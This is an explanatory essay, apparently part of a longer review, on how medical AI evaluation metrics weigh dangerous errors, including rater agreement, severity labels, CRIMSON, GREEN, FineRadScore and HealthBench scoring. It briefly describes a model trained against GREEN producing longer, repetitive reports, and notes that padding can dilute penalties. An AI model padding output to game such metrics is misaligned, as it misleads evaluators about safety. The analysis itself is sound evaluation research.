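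"Concordant" here means that all three ratings fall within a 3-point range. This is a sensible test of agreement on whether an action is a good idea, which the RAND/UCLA method was designed to judge, but a weak test of agreement on severity, because each severity tier on the NOHARM scale is one point wide. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 are concordant, even though one physician thinks leaving out the action could do mild harm, another moderate and the third severe.

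The test is weak because three physicians who agree that an action is appropriate would always count as concordant, even if they chose between 7, 8 and 9 at random.

By a stricter measure, 84% of actions had identical or nearly identical ratings, where "nearly" means that two physicians matched and the third was one point away. The three random physicians would manage this in 15 of 27 possible combinations, or 56%, so the real physicians did clearly better. But ratings of 9, 9 and 8 also count as nearly identical, even though the physicians disagree about whether the harm is severe. The share of actions on which all three chose the same tier must therefore be lower than 84%, unless every near match was exact.

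Wu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.784 between physicians, but it measures agreement on whether a piece of advice contained a given action, not agreement on severity.

### What the unanimity rule does

Wu and colleagues call attributing severe harm "inherently noisy", so they downgrade an error from severe to moderate unless all three physicians agree that it is severe.

Suppose that three physicians each recognize a truly severe error 80% of the time and mistake a moderate error for a severe one 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three recognize a severe error is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

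| Physicians who must say "severe" | Severe errors labeled severe | Moderate errors labeled severe |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99% | 27% |
| At least two | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false alarms, but in this example it also means that almost half of the severe errors are scored as moderate. A simple majority would still rate most of them as severe and allow few false alarms. Real physicians share training and habits, so their mistakes overlap and the rules would differ less than they do in this example.

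The rule makes sense if the aim is to be sure that every error labeled severe really is severe, but it is less well suited to a score meant to detect dangerous errors. NOHARM penalizes a severe error three times as heavily as a moderate one, so one dissenting physician removes two-thirds of the penalty. The rule also favors systems whose dangerous errors are hard to recognize, because those errors are penalized less than equally dangerous ones that are obvious.

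### Writing the grades down

A written rubric might reduce disagreement by defining each severity level. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested one on AI-written notes of medical consultations, which raise a similar problem to diagnostic reports. Their rubric grades each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.

Two clinicians regraded findings that already had grades under the rubric. An independent clinician matched the existing grade on 9 of 12 findings, and a physician on the research team matched it on 16 of 20. Of the 32 regrades, 25 matched exactly and the other seven were one grade off.

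This is promising, but weaker evidence than it may seem. The clinicians graded different findings, so the study measured how well each agreed with the existing grades rather than with the other clinician. Agreement within one grade is also easy to reach on a three-level scale. Two people grading at random would reach it in seven of nine combinations, missing only when one chose "critical" and the other "peripheral". The exact matches are more impressive, since random grading would produce them only a third of the time. But neither clinician graded the same findings without the rubric, so how much it helped them is unknown.

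Fox and colleagues found much higher agreement between language models as graders with the rubric (kappa 0.662) than without it (0.177), but they also changed the pair of models and the items.

When the two clinicians disagreed with the existing grades, one tended to grade more strictly and the other more leniently. This could distort a comparison of AI systems even if each clinician is consistent. If the stricter clinician grades system A and the more lenient one grades system B, system B will look safer than it is. Having both clinicians grade the same mix of reports from each system largely removes the problem.

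### One severity per disease

Raters can also agree perfectly on a label that is wrong for the patient. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) documents a case of this in a test of diagnostic advice, where AI models read a short summary of a synthetic patient's symptoms and decide whether the patient needs more than routine care. The original benchmark took its severity labels from DDXPlus, a public data set that assigns one fixed severity to each of 49 conditions.

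Labeling severity by condition works badly when the condition can be either trivial or dangerous. Anemia is often mild, so the data set treats it as benign. One patient with anemia got the benign label despite having black stools, which can mean bleeding in the stomach or upper bowel, and taking a blood thinner, which makes any bleeding harder to stop. The benchmark also had the opposite error. A laryngitis case with no airway symptoms was labeled dangerous because the data set's diagnostic software had suggested epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the airway.

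Cortico Health Technologies audited 150 cases against a new reference based on medical literature. The reference reached a decision on 142 of them and left 8 uncertain. The old labels agreed with it on 105 of the 142 (74%) and disagreed on 37:

| Cause of disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| One severity for the whole condition | 25 |
| Software suggested a danger that the symptoms didn't support | 5 |
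| Errors in converting the data to text | 3 |
| Conditions that were missing or impossible to identify from the summary | 2 |
| Genuine ambiguity | 2 |

The wrong labels had a large effect on penalties. Across seven models, the benchmark applied its heaviest penalty 156 times, but the answer was unsafe according to the reference in only 89 of those cases (57%). For GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the stronger models, this was true in just 1 of 9 cases. The benchmark also passed or did not score 140 of the 325 answers (43%) that were unsafe according to the reference. Raising the penalty for dangerous errors would have made these results worse, because so many of the heaviest penalties were for safe answers.

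Two AI models wrote the audit's reference labels, and the benchmark's authors settled the 28 cases on which the models differed, so the audit doesn't measure agreement between clinicians. Clinicians first noticed the bad labels while reviewing earlier results, but their check of the new labels was still under way in October 2026. The percentages could therefore change, though the anemia example is clear enough without expert review.

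More raters would not have fixed the anemia label, because the question was about anemia in general and not about this patient. Three physicians asked how dangerous anemia is might all have said "not very". They needed to see the patient, or at least to know about the black stools and the blood thinner. CRIMSON adjusts for age and the reason for the scan to try to avoid the same fault in X-ray reports.

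### What to do with a disputed label

When raters have seen the right information and still disagree, the method for turning their answers into a score can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose a severe error adds 3 penalty points and a moderate one adds 1. Model A makes ten errors, and two of three physicians rate each one severe while the third rates it moderate. Model B makes six errors whose severity nobody disputes, four severe and two moderate, for a total of 14 points.

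| Treatment of disputed errors | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0 | 14 | A |
| Count as severe only if unanimous | 10 | 14 | A |
| Average the three penalties | 23.3 | 14 | B |
| Follow the majority | 30 | 14 | B |
| Keep the lowest and highest totals | 10 to 30 | 14 | Unclear |

Leaving out disputed items is the strictest form of consensus. Baharoon and colleagues did this for RadJudge, their set of 30 test cases, by requiring three cardiothoracic radiologists to agree on the right order of the drafts. This is reasonable for checking whether a metric gets clear cases right, but riskier for comparing models, because unclear cases are often the difficult ones. When Cortico Health Technologies replaced the old labels, it set aside patients whose summaries didn't settle the answer. In the audit, 27.0% of the models' answers on those cases were unsafe according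 to the reference, compared with 14.8% on the cases it kept.

Raters can also discuss a case until they agree. This may correct an oversight, for example if a radiologist hadn't noticed that the patient takes a blood thinner. But a senior or stubborn colleague can also win the argument, and the final label doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

Averaging keeps more information than a unanimity rule, and it becomes more reliable with more raters. If the correlation between two raters is *r*, a standard formula (Spearman–Brown) estimates the reliability of the average of *n* raters:

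reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When raters' labels correlate at 0.4, one rater's labels are poor evidence, but the average of six has an estimated reliability of 0.8. This estimate assumes that the raters are about equally good and that their individual quirks cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove a blind spot that most of them share. It can also produce a position that nobody holds. If half the panel believes a missing tube should count as dangerous and the other half believes it shouldn't count at all, the panel needs to agree on a rule instead of averaging the labels.

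A written rubric is the natural first step because it can resolve disagreements about rules before grading starts. Averaging the raters' scores can then reduce the remaining scatter. Neither step shows how much the final ranking still depends on the raters.

Reporting a range of totals shows how much the score depends on the severity labels. In the example, Model A's total could be anywhere from 10 to 30, so the labels don't support a claim that either model is safer. A range may leave close competitors without a clear order, which is awkward for a leaderboard. Published confidence intervals usually don't include this uncertainty. Wu and colleagues, for example, calculate theirs by repeatedly resampling the cases, which shows how the scores might change with different patients but keeps the severity labels fixed. Recalculating the scores with each physician's labels in turn would show whether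 the models' ranking depends on who assigned the labels.

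## Scoring a report by its weighted findings

Developers have published several formulas for turning the severity labels on an imaging report's errors into a score. These formulas can rank the same two reports differently, even in a simple case. Suppose the reference report on a chest X-ray lists a tension pneumothorax, a moderate pleural effusion and a cervical rib (a usually harmless extra rib). Report A omits only the pneumothorax, Report B omits only the other two findings, and neither adds anything false. A plain error count favors Report A because it has one error and Report B has two, but a patient could die if a doctor relied on Report A.

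### GREEN: counting only significant errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, use the simplest formula that takes any account of severity:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If no findings match, the score is 0. The six types of error are a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference report doesn't include, and the omission of a comparison that it does include. A language model with about 7 billion parameters counts the matching findings and errors. It was trained on 100,000 pairs of reports annotated by GPT-4.

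Report A has two matched findings and one significant error, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67. Report B has one matched finding. Missing the effusion is a significant error but missing the cervical rib is not, so it scores 1/2, or 0.50. GREEN therefore ranks the dangerous report first, as the plain count does.

This happens because GREEN accounts for severity in errors but not in matches. Report A gets as much credit for mentioning the cervical rib as Report B gets for mentioning the pneumothorax. If the formula also excluded insignificant matches, each report would have one match and one error, and both would score 0.50. That would be an improvement, but a two-level scale can't do better than a tie here.

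How much an error lowers the score also depends on how much else the report gets right. One significant error lowers the score of a report with two matches from 1 to 0.67, but it lowers the score of a report with nine matches only to 0.90. A model can therefore reduce the effect of a dangerous error by adding more statements that match. Corbière and colleagues write that when the developers of the CheXalign system used GREEN as a training reward, it gave higher scores to reports up to 2.5 times as long, and most of the extra length was repetition.

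GREEN did badly on the 400 pairs of reports in *ReEvalMed*. It averaged 74.30 out of 100 on the half that contain a significant error and 74.76 on the half that contain only a harmless change. The way the researchers built the pairs probably explains part of this. They kept plenty of unchanged text around the significant errors, which GREEN counts as matches, but often cut the harmless pairs down to the changed passage. A report with three matches and one correctly identified error scores 75. A report with a single reworded finding scores 100 if the grader classifies the rewording as harmless and 0 if it doesn't, so a grader that was right three times out of four would also average 75 on those reports.

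### FineRadScore: grading each correction

FineRadScore gives each line correction points according to its severity grade:

| Grade | Points |
|---|---|
| Not actionable | 1 |
| Actionable, not urgent | 2 |
| Urgent | 3 |
| Emergent | 4 |

A report that needs no corrections gets 0, and lower scores are better. *FineRadScore* uses the highest grade in a report to check the severity ratings against radiologists' ratings, and the sum of all the grades to compare the metric with others on ReXVal.

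Report A needs one line inserted, for the pneumothorax (4 points), so its maximum and its sum are both 4. Report B needs two, for the effusion (2 points) and the rib (1 point), so its maximum is 2 and its sum is 3. Report B has the lower score by both methods, so it ranks first.

The sum separates the two reports by a narrow margin. If the model grades the missing pneumothorax as urgent instead of emergent, the reports tie at 3. Errors of that size are common. The model's highest grade for a report differed from the radiologist's by an average of 0.84 levels on one data set and 0.62 on another. The sum also depends on how the model divides its corrections. If it inserts the effusion and the rib in one line, that line gets one grade, and Report B's total may fall to 2.

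Taking the maximum avoids this problem but counts only the worst error, so a draft that misses three emergencies scores the same as a draft that misses one.

Adding the grades has the opposite weakness, because trivial corrections accumulate. The developers tested FineRadScore on paraphrased drafts that meant the same as the reference, where the right number of corrections is zero. The GPT-4 version made an average of 0.75 corrections per report, and the Claude 3 Opus version made 3.5. Most were "not actionable", but at 1 point or more each, the Claude version's corrections would still add at least 3.5 points per report on average. A perfectly accurate report worded differently from the reference could score almost as badly as Report A.

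### An ultrasound scheme with three separate losses

Ultrasound reports are also difficult to score because they may describe things that the saved frames don't show. The operator sees a moving image for several minutes but saves only a few still frames. In *Beyond Report Imitation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist check statements from original reports against these frames. The radiologist found no support for about a quarter of the statements that could be checked. The researchers therefore score AI reports only against findings that appear to be visible in the saved frames.

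Their scheme gives a key finding a weight of 3, another visible finding 2 and an optional one 1. These labels describe a finding's priority in the report, which is related to danger but not the same thing. The scheme then calculates three losses, each between 0 and 1:

missed = weight of missed findings / weight of all reference findings

wrong = sum of (error weight / 3) over wrong statements / number of clinical statements in the draft

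extra = sum of (error weight / 3) over unsupported statements / number of clinical statements in the draft

A partly matched finding counts as half missed. Wrong and extra statements have weights of 1 to 3 according to their type. The final score is out of 100:

score = 40 × (1 − missed) + 35 × (1 − wrong) + 25 × (1 − extra)

Suppose the pneumothorax on the chest X-ray is a key finding (weight 3), the effusion a visible one (weight 2) and the rib finding optional (weight 1), for a total weight of 6. Report A misses the pneumothorax and Report B misses the other two, so each misses 3 of the 6. Neither report contains a wrong or extra statement, so both score 20 + 35 + 25 = 80. Missing the emergency therefore lowers the score by the same amount as missing the two lesser findings together.

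Because the losses are separate, a blank report loses all 40 points for missed findings but none for wrong or unsupported statements, so it scores 60. Yang and colleagues tested four models developed by other groups, and blank reports would have scored higher than all of them, since their averages ranged from 49 to 55. A blank report's 0 for missed findings would be obvious in the published results, which list the three parts separately, but it can't be seen in the combined score.

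A false statement also lowers the score less in a longer report. One unsupported statement of the worst type takes 12.5 points off a draft with two clinical statements, but only 2.5 points off a draft with ten. Missing the only key finding can take off as much as 40 points.

The check against human judgment was small. One radiologist rated reports for 30 cases from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them. For the researchers' own model, the score had a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.70 with those ratings.

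### CRIMSON, step by step

In CRIMSON, Baharoon and colleagues weight the four levels described earlier at 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for an actionable but non-urgent one, 0.25 for a non-actionable one and 0 for one that is expected or benign. GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from both reports, assigns the levels and matches the findings, and the score is then calculated arithmetically.

The first step is to add up the weights of everything in the reference. In the example, the pneumothorax counts 1, the effusion 0.5 and the cervical rib 0.25:

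*W* = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75

Next, the draft earns credit for each finding it shares with the reference. If all the details are right, the credit equals the finding's weight *w*. Each significant mistake in a detail, such as the wrong side, adds 0.5 to an error total *E* for that finding, and the credit shrinks:

credit = *w* × *w* / (*w* + *E*)

The fraction has the same form as GREEN, with the finding's weight in place of the matches and its detail errors in place of the significant errors. It produces the following credits:

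| Finding | No detail errors | One significant detail error | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Actionable, non-urgent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Non-actionable | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A wrong detail deducts more points from an urgent finding (0.33) than from a non-actionable one (0.17), but a smaller share of that finding's credit. The credit never reaches zero, so naming a finding with several wrong details always earns more than leaving it out. This suits drafts that a radiologist will check.

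The third step subtracts the weights of any false findings. If *C* is the total credit and *F* is the total weight of the false findings, then:

raw score = (*C* − *F*) / *W*

Report A earns 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and has no false findings, so it scores 0.75/1.75, or 0.43. Report B earns 1 for the pneumothorax and scores 1/1.75, or 0.57. CRIMSON therefore ranks Report B, the safer report, first.

The formula has no separate term for missed findings. A draft that misses a finding of weight *w* gets no credit for it, which lowers the score by *w*/*W*. As long as the score stays positive, a false finding of the same weight lowers it by the same amount, so inventing an effusion is penalized as much as missing one.

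Here is how the four formulas score the two reports:

| Scheme | Report A (misses the pneumothorax) | Report B (misses the effusion and rib) | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error count (lower is better) | 1 | 2 | A |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 0.50 | A |
| FineRadScore, sum (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | B |
| FineRadScore, maximum (lower is better) | 4 | 2 | B |
| Ultrasound scheme | 80 | 80 | Tie |
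| CRIMSON | 0.43 | 0.57 | B |

CRIMSON's ranking of Report B above Report A is not very robust. Suppose the reference also lists a consolidation, which Report A mentions and Report B misses. The total weight rises to 2.25, and Report A now scores 0.56 to Report B's 0.44, because its two actionable findings weigh as much as one emergency and the rib finding adds further weight.

A single wrong detail can also reverse the order of the reports. If Report B puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, its credit for that finding drops from 1 to 0.67 and its score drops to 0.38, below Report A's 0.43. The finding gets partial credit because the radiologist still learns from Report B that there is a pneumothorax.

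### Scores below zero

A draft can contain any number of false findings, so the raw score has no lower limit. The last step keeps it above −1. When the false findings outweigh the credit, let *x* = *F* − *C* be the excess. Then:

CRIMSON = −*x* / (1 + *x*)

To see this at work, start with Report A and add false findings one at a time.

| Report A plus | Credit | False findings | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|
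| Nothing | 0.75 | 0 | 0.43 |
| A false consolidation | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| A false nodule as well | 0.75 | 1 | −0.20 |
| A false tension pneumothorax on the other side as well | 0.75 | 2 | −0.56 |

Each further invention pushes the score closer to −1 but by less and less, since *x*/(1 + *x*) is always below 1.

Baharoon and colleagues assume that a radiologist without AI help starts from a template for a normal X-ray and adds whatever is abnormal. The unedited template scores 0 whenever the reference has an abnormality that counts, because it earns no credit and contains no false findings. A draft that scores below 0 would probably take more work to correct than the template.

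If the reference has no abnormalities, or only expected or benign ones, *W* is 0 and the division is impossible. CRIMSON then gives the draft a score of 1 if none of its false findings carry weight. Otherwise, it applies the formula for negative scores, with *x* equal to *F*.

### Dividing by each patient's own total

Dividing by *W* does not change the order of the drafts for a single patient. They all have the same reference, so the draft with the largest *C* − *F* always comes first. But comparing models means averaging scores over many patients, and dividing by *W* removes much of the severity weighting from that average.

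If a patient's only abnormality is a tension pneumothorax, which has a weight of 1, a draft that misses it scores 0/1, or 0. A draft that misses a cervical rib, which has a weight of 0.25, also scores 0 (0/0.25) if the patient has no other abnormality. The weights don't affect these scores because each reference report contains only one finding.

A trivial false finding on a normal X-ray lowers the score more than a missed tension pneumothorax does. If a draft reports a cervical rib that isn't there, *x* is 0.25 and the score is −0.25/1.25, or −0.2. A correct report would have scored 1, so the false rib lowers the score by 1.2 points, compared with 1 point for the missed pneumothorax.

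Suppose three models each report on the same three patients, and each model makes a single mistake:

| Patient | Model X misses the pneumothorax | Model Y misses the rib | Model Z invents a rib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone tension pneumothorax | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lone cervical rib | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal X-ray | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **0.67** | **0.60** |

Model X has missed an emergency and ties with Model Y, whose mistake hardly matters. Model Z comes last for an equally harmless mistake.

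Missing the same pneumothorax also lowers the score less in sicker patients. The loss is 1 point if the pneumothorax is the only finding and 0.57 in the running example. In a patient who also has four actionable findings, *W* is 3 and the loss falls to 0.33. Intensive care patients often have several abnormalities, so missing an emergency in one of these patients may barely affect a model's average score.

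Dividing keeps patients with long lists of findings from dominating the average. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for dividing in its own metric, which compares a draft with the X-ray itself and needs no reference report. That metric weights findings by relevance to the reason for the scan, then divides by the best score attainable for that image, so that X-rays with more clear-cut findings don't get larger scores. Dividing also suits CRIMSON's interpretation of zero, because if a draft misses a patient's only finding, the radiologist might as well have started from the template, whatever the finding was. The average is therefore a reasonable measure of how useful the drafts are, but it fits less well with the stated aim that missing a life-threatening abnormality "should dominate the evaluation."

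One remedy is to add up the credits and false findings for all patients, then divide once by the total weight of all the references, which is 1.25 in the example. Model X then scores 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, while Models Y and Z each score 1/1.25, or 0.80. The missed emergency now counts four times as much as either mistake about a rib. The drawback is that sicker patients count for more, and a correct report on a normal X-ray earns no credit.

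Another option is to count errors without dividing. RadMatch, a metric that Corbière and colleagues developed, sorts findings into critical, urgent, notable and routine, and counts the errors in the top three tiers. If a draft and its reference describe the same finding at different tiers, the higher tier applies, so understating an emergency counts as an error about an emergency. Assuming a cervical rib is routine, Model X would have one counted error and Models Y and Z would have none.

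But unlike CRIMSON, the count doesn't distinguish among significant errors within a case. Reports A and B would tie, with one significant error each, because a moderate effusion is notable. A reader would need another RadMatch measure to tell them apart, the share of critical and urgent findings that the draft conveys without a major error. Report A scores 0 and Report B scores 1.

### Agreement with radiologists on ReXVal

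Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on ReXVal, which has four drafts per case. The drafts are real reports on other patients, though researchers often treat them as stand-ins for AI reports. The data set's creators chose each one because it scored well against the reference on one of four older metrics. The tests below use the four sets separately, so each correlation comes from 50 drafts, one per patient.

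Besides the CRIMSON score, they tested a plain count of the errors it identifies and a weighted count, which adds up their severity weights. The table gives each one's Kendall's tau with the radiologists' counts of significant errors.

| Metric used to select the drafts | GREEN score | CRIMSON score | GREEN, plain count | CRIMSON, plain count | CRIMSON, weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
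| BERTScore | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| RadGraph | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

*Results from Baharoon and colleagues.*

Weighting the errors improved CRIMSON's count by 0.04 to 0.08 in all four sets, but with 50 drafts, gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance. On the CheXbert set, for example, the 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.83 for the plain count and from 0.67 to 0.86 for the weighted one. Improvement in every set is encouraging, but the four sets share the same 50 patients, so they are not independent tests. On the BLEU set, GREEN's plain count did slightly better than CRIMSON's weighted count.

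Even a clear improvement would only partly support the weights. The radiologists' count treats every significant error as 1, whether it is a missed tension pneumothorax or a missed effusion, so the test can't show whether an urgent error should count twice as much as an actionable one. Weighting could produce the improvement just by reducing the influence of errors that the radiologists considered insignificant.

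The CRIMSON score did worse than the weighted count in all four sets and beat the GREEN score in only two. Some of this is expected, because a score that gives credit for matches measures something different from a count of errors. Dividing by *W* may also contribute, because these correlations compare drafts for different patients.

GREEN shows the same pattern. Ostmeier and colleagues compared it with the radiologists' total error counts on all 200 drafts and found a tau of 0.63 for the score but 0.79 for the plain count. Summing FineRadScore's grades gave a tau of 0.70 with GPT-4 and 0.74 with Claude 3 Opus.

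Agreement with error counts may not be the best goal, however. Ostmeier and colleagues also asked two radiologists which of two AI drafts they preferred for each of 100 X-rays, and excluded the cases on which the radiologists disagreed. The GREEN score matched their preference 62% of the time (interval 49% to 75%) and the plain count 57% (43% to 70%). This is the reverse of the order on ReXVal, but the intervals are wide and neither result is clearly better than chance.

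### Tests by other groups

Schwartz and colleagues found that when the ReXVal drafts are pooled, the number of errors radiologists found has a correlation of 0.55 with report length alone, so a metric can look good partly by tracking length. They therefore compared only drafts for the same X-ray, using the number of false and missed findings. This comparison also removes the effect of CRIMSON's division by *W*.

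Every correlation was lower in this stricter test. CRIMSON had the highest, at 0.48, followed by GREEN at 0.40 and RadFact at 0.36. BLEU was slightly below zero. CRIMSON's advantage over GREEN came from false findings, where it ordered 78% of the pairs correctly, compared with 71% for GREEN. On missed findings, which include errors like Report A's, both ordered about 69% correctly.

They also had two radiologists mark the errors in 100 AI-written reports, half by MAIRA-2 and half by LLaVA-Rad. Here they compared pairs of reports on different X-rays. When reports were ordered by false findings, CRIMSON's ordering matched each radiologist's about 76% of the time. For missed findings, it matched one radiologist's 63% of the time and the other's 49%, which is no better than chance. The other reference-based metrics did little better with the second radiologist, at 48% to 57%, so CRIMSON's formula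 is probably not the main cause of the low agreement. The two radiologists agreed with each other on only 63% to 66% of these pairs.

Corbière and colleagues found a larger gap, in favor of their own metric, RadMatch. On ReXVal, with both metrics using GPT-5.2, their paper reports a tau of 0.79 between RadMatch and the radiologists' total error counts, and 0.65 for CRIMSON. Some of the gap may arise because RadMatch's figure is for an error count, and counts tend to do better than scores on this data set. On RadEvalExpert, which has 624 drafts by three AI models, RadMatch reached 0.52 for significant errors, and no earlier metric reached half of that.

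CRIMSON's rules are specific to chest X-rays, but it came second on the CT reports with planted errors. Its tau with the radiologists' significant errors was 0.35, compared with 0.45 for RadMatch and 0.40 between the radiologists. Both comparison studies come from teams with a competing metric, so their results deserve some of the same caution as those from CRIMSON's developers.

### RadJudge and RadPref

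Baharoon and colleagues built the other two tests of CRIMSON themselves. RadJudge has 30 cases in ten categories, and a metric passes a case if it ranks the drafts in the order that the test's three radiologists agreed on. If the radiologists considered two drafts equivalent, the metric's scores for them must be within 0.01 of each other.

CRIMSON passed all 30 cases. GREEN passed 10, CheXbert and RadCliQ 8 each, BERTScore 6, RadGraph 5, BLEU 4 and ROUGE-L 2. Many of the categories correspond closely to CRIMSON's own rules, such as those on patient context, normal findings, measurement errors and partial credit. Its perfect score therefore shows that it follows those rules, at least in clear-cut cases, while the radiologists' agreement shows that the rules are sensible.

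RadPref is less closely tied to the rules. The researchers produced its pairs of drafts in several ways, including using the medical AI model MedGemma and a language model that added, removed or altered findings. They then checked whether the difference between a metric's scores for the two drafts matched the difference between the radiologists' overall ratings. CRIMSON matched the radiologists more closely than any other metric they tried, and nearly as closely as the radiologists matched each other.

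The result depends on what the radiologists are asked. When Corbière and colleagues instead used RadPref's counts of significant errors as the standard, RadMatch had a tau of 0.63. The best earlier metric was RadFact, at 0.53, even though it has no severity weights. The counts treat all significant errors equally, so a metric can't score higher by recognizing the worst ones. It can with the overall ratings, but those also reflect everything else the radiologists liked or disliked about a draft.

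RadJudge and RadPref both compare drafts for the same patient, where dividing by *W* can't change the order. So a metric could get a perfect score on either test and still give Models X and Y the same average.

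## Penalty points, weighted recall and automatic fails

CRIMSON and the other formulas for imaging reports compare a draft with the findings in a reference report. Rubrics score it against a written list of criteria instead. The best-documented rubrics with severity rules grade AI answers to medical questions and AI consultation advice, not diagnostic reports, but the same arithmetic would work for reports. The rubrics differ mainly in how far good work elsewhere can make up for a dangerous error.

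### Signed points in HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test AI answers in health conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide in the UK government's open collection of AI tests, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and its 5,000 conversations come with more than 48,000 criteria. Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An automated grader decides, one criterion at a time, whether an answer meets it. Meeting a positive criterion earns points and meeting a negative one loses them:

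score = points of all criteria met / total of the positive points available

The guide's sample rubric is for a 45-year-old woman with diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
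| Recommends consulting a healthcare provider about the dose | +4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 |
| Explains things in an overly technical way | −2 |

Suppose one answer meets all four positive criteria but also invents a high blood sugar reading, which could lead the woman to take too much insulin. It scores (22 − 8)/22, or 0.64. A second answer that invents nothing but covers only monitoring and dosing scores 11/22, or 0.50, so the dangerous answer ranks first. Even the maximum penalty of 10 points would leave the dangerous answer ahead, at 0.55.

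The effect of a penalty also depends on how many positive points the rubric contains. Ten penalty points lower the score by 0.5 if there are 20 positive points, but by only 0.1 if there are 100. A dangerous statement therefore lowers the score less when physicians add more positive criteria to the rubric, much as it does in CRIMSON when there are more findings.

An answer that omits something normally loses only the points it would have earned for including it. Physicians can increase the penalty by also listing the omission as a negative criterion. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a patient with hemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting. The patient is bleeding into a joint despite treatment, and blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the doctor in its first two sentences to call for help,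 and loses 10 for failing to direct the doctor to emergency help. It earns 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. A complete answer scores 25/25, while one that leaves out only the call for help scores 5/25, or 0.2.

### Where scores stop at zero

Ravichandran and colleagues graded an answer that DR. INFO, their own company's assistant, gave to the hemophilia question. The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the doctor to call for help, so its score works out to (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12.

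HealthBench keeps negative scores for individual answers and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, so a harmful answer can offset points earned by good ones. Inspect Evals and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official procedure, both describe the scoring rule this way.

Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode instead raises every negative answer score to 0, which can only increase the average. They took the scores of several competing models from published results, so if they scored DR. INFO as their pseudocode indicates, the comparison gives their own system a small advantage.

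The limit on the final average affects only very weak models. It would give models averaging −0.01 and −0.30 the same score of 0.0. *MeditronFO* (2026) lists a score of 0.0 for Apertus-8B-Instruct on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and explains that the model's actual average was below zero.

### What changed in 2026

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from cases that verified doctors answered in online medical communities, uses the same point range and the same division. But it sets a minimum score of zero for every case, not just for the average, so further dangerous errors don't lower the score of an answer already at zero. The hemophilia answer would score 0 instead of −0.12. If it also recommended something dangerous with a 10-point penalty, HealthBench would lower its score to −0.52, while LiveMedBench would leave it at 0.

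The points also come from a different source, a small language model called Qwen3-4B. It turns each doctor's reply into criteria and assigns their values, with instructions to reserve the extreme values for life-critical details. Two physicians checked a sample of 292 criteria for accuracy and relevance, which is useful but doesn't show that the points match the danger of each error.

OpenAI's own successor, HealthBench Professional, covers conversations with clinicians. It has 525 of them and 1,135 criteria, according to Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?* That is about two criteria per conversation, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench. It also introduced an adjustment for length, which *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives as:

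adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

An answer of 4,400 characters loses about 0.07, and one shorter than 2,000 characters gains a little. The adjustment addresses a weakness of signed points, which give longer answers more chances to meet positive criteria. In *MeditronFO*, extra medical training raised the HealthBench score of the model Apertus-70B by about 10 points out of 100, but its average answer also grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After a length adjustment, the gain was 4.6 points. Penalizing length makes it harder to offset a dangerous statement by writing more, but it penalizes a vital warning as much per character as padding.

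MentalHealthBench relies more on penalties, which make up 39% of its 5,262 criteria. Many of them cover several mistakes at once, in the form "at least one of the following". An answer that makes any one of the listed mistakes loses the full penalty, and it loses nothing more for making others on the list. Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separate ones, shared the points equally and regraded the same answers. Scores on MentalHealthBench mostly rose, by up to 1.75 points out of 100, and the order of the four models stayed the same. Splitting can make the scoring more lenient on dangerous errors. If a 9-point penalty covers three dangerous acts, an answer containing one of them loses 9 points before the split and only 3 after it.

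### Dangers that nobody listed

A penalty works only if someone anticipated the error. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting a single medical error in an answer and scoring both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. In one example, the error made a dose a hundred times too high, and the score barely changed.

On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the original answer and the version with a planted error most often tied. Counting a tie as half a win, the original won about 60% of the time on HealthBench, where chance would be 50%, and close to 50% on HealthBench Professional, which has far fewer criteria. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of the planted errors, and 80% of their judgments were that the error would change the diagnosis or management.

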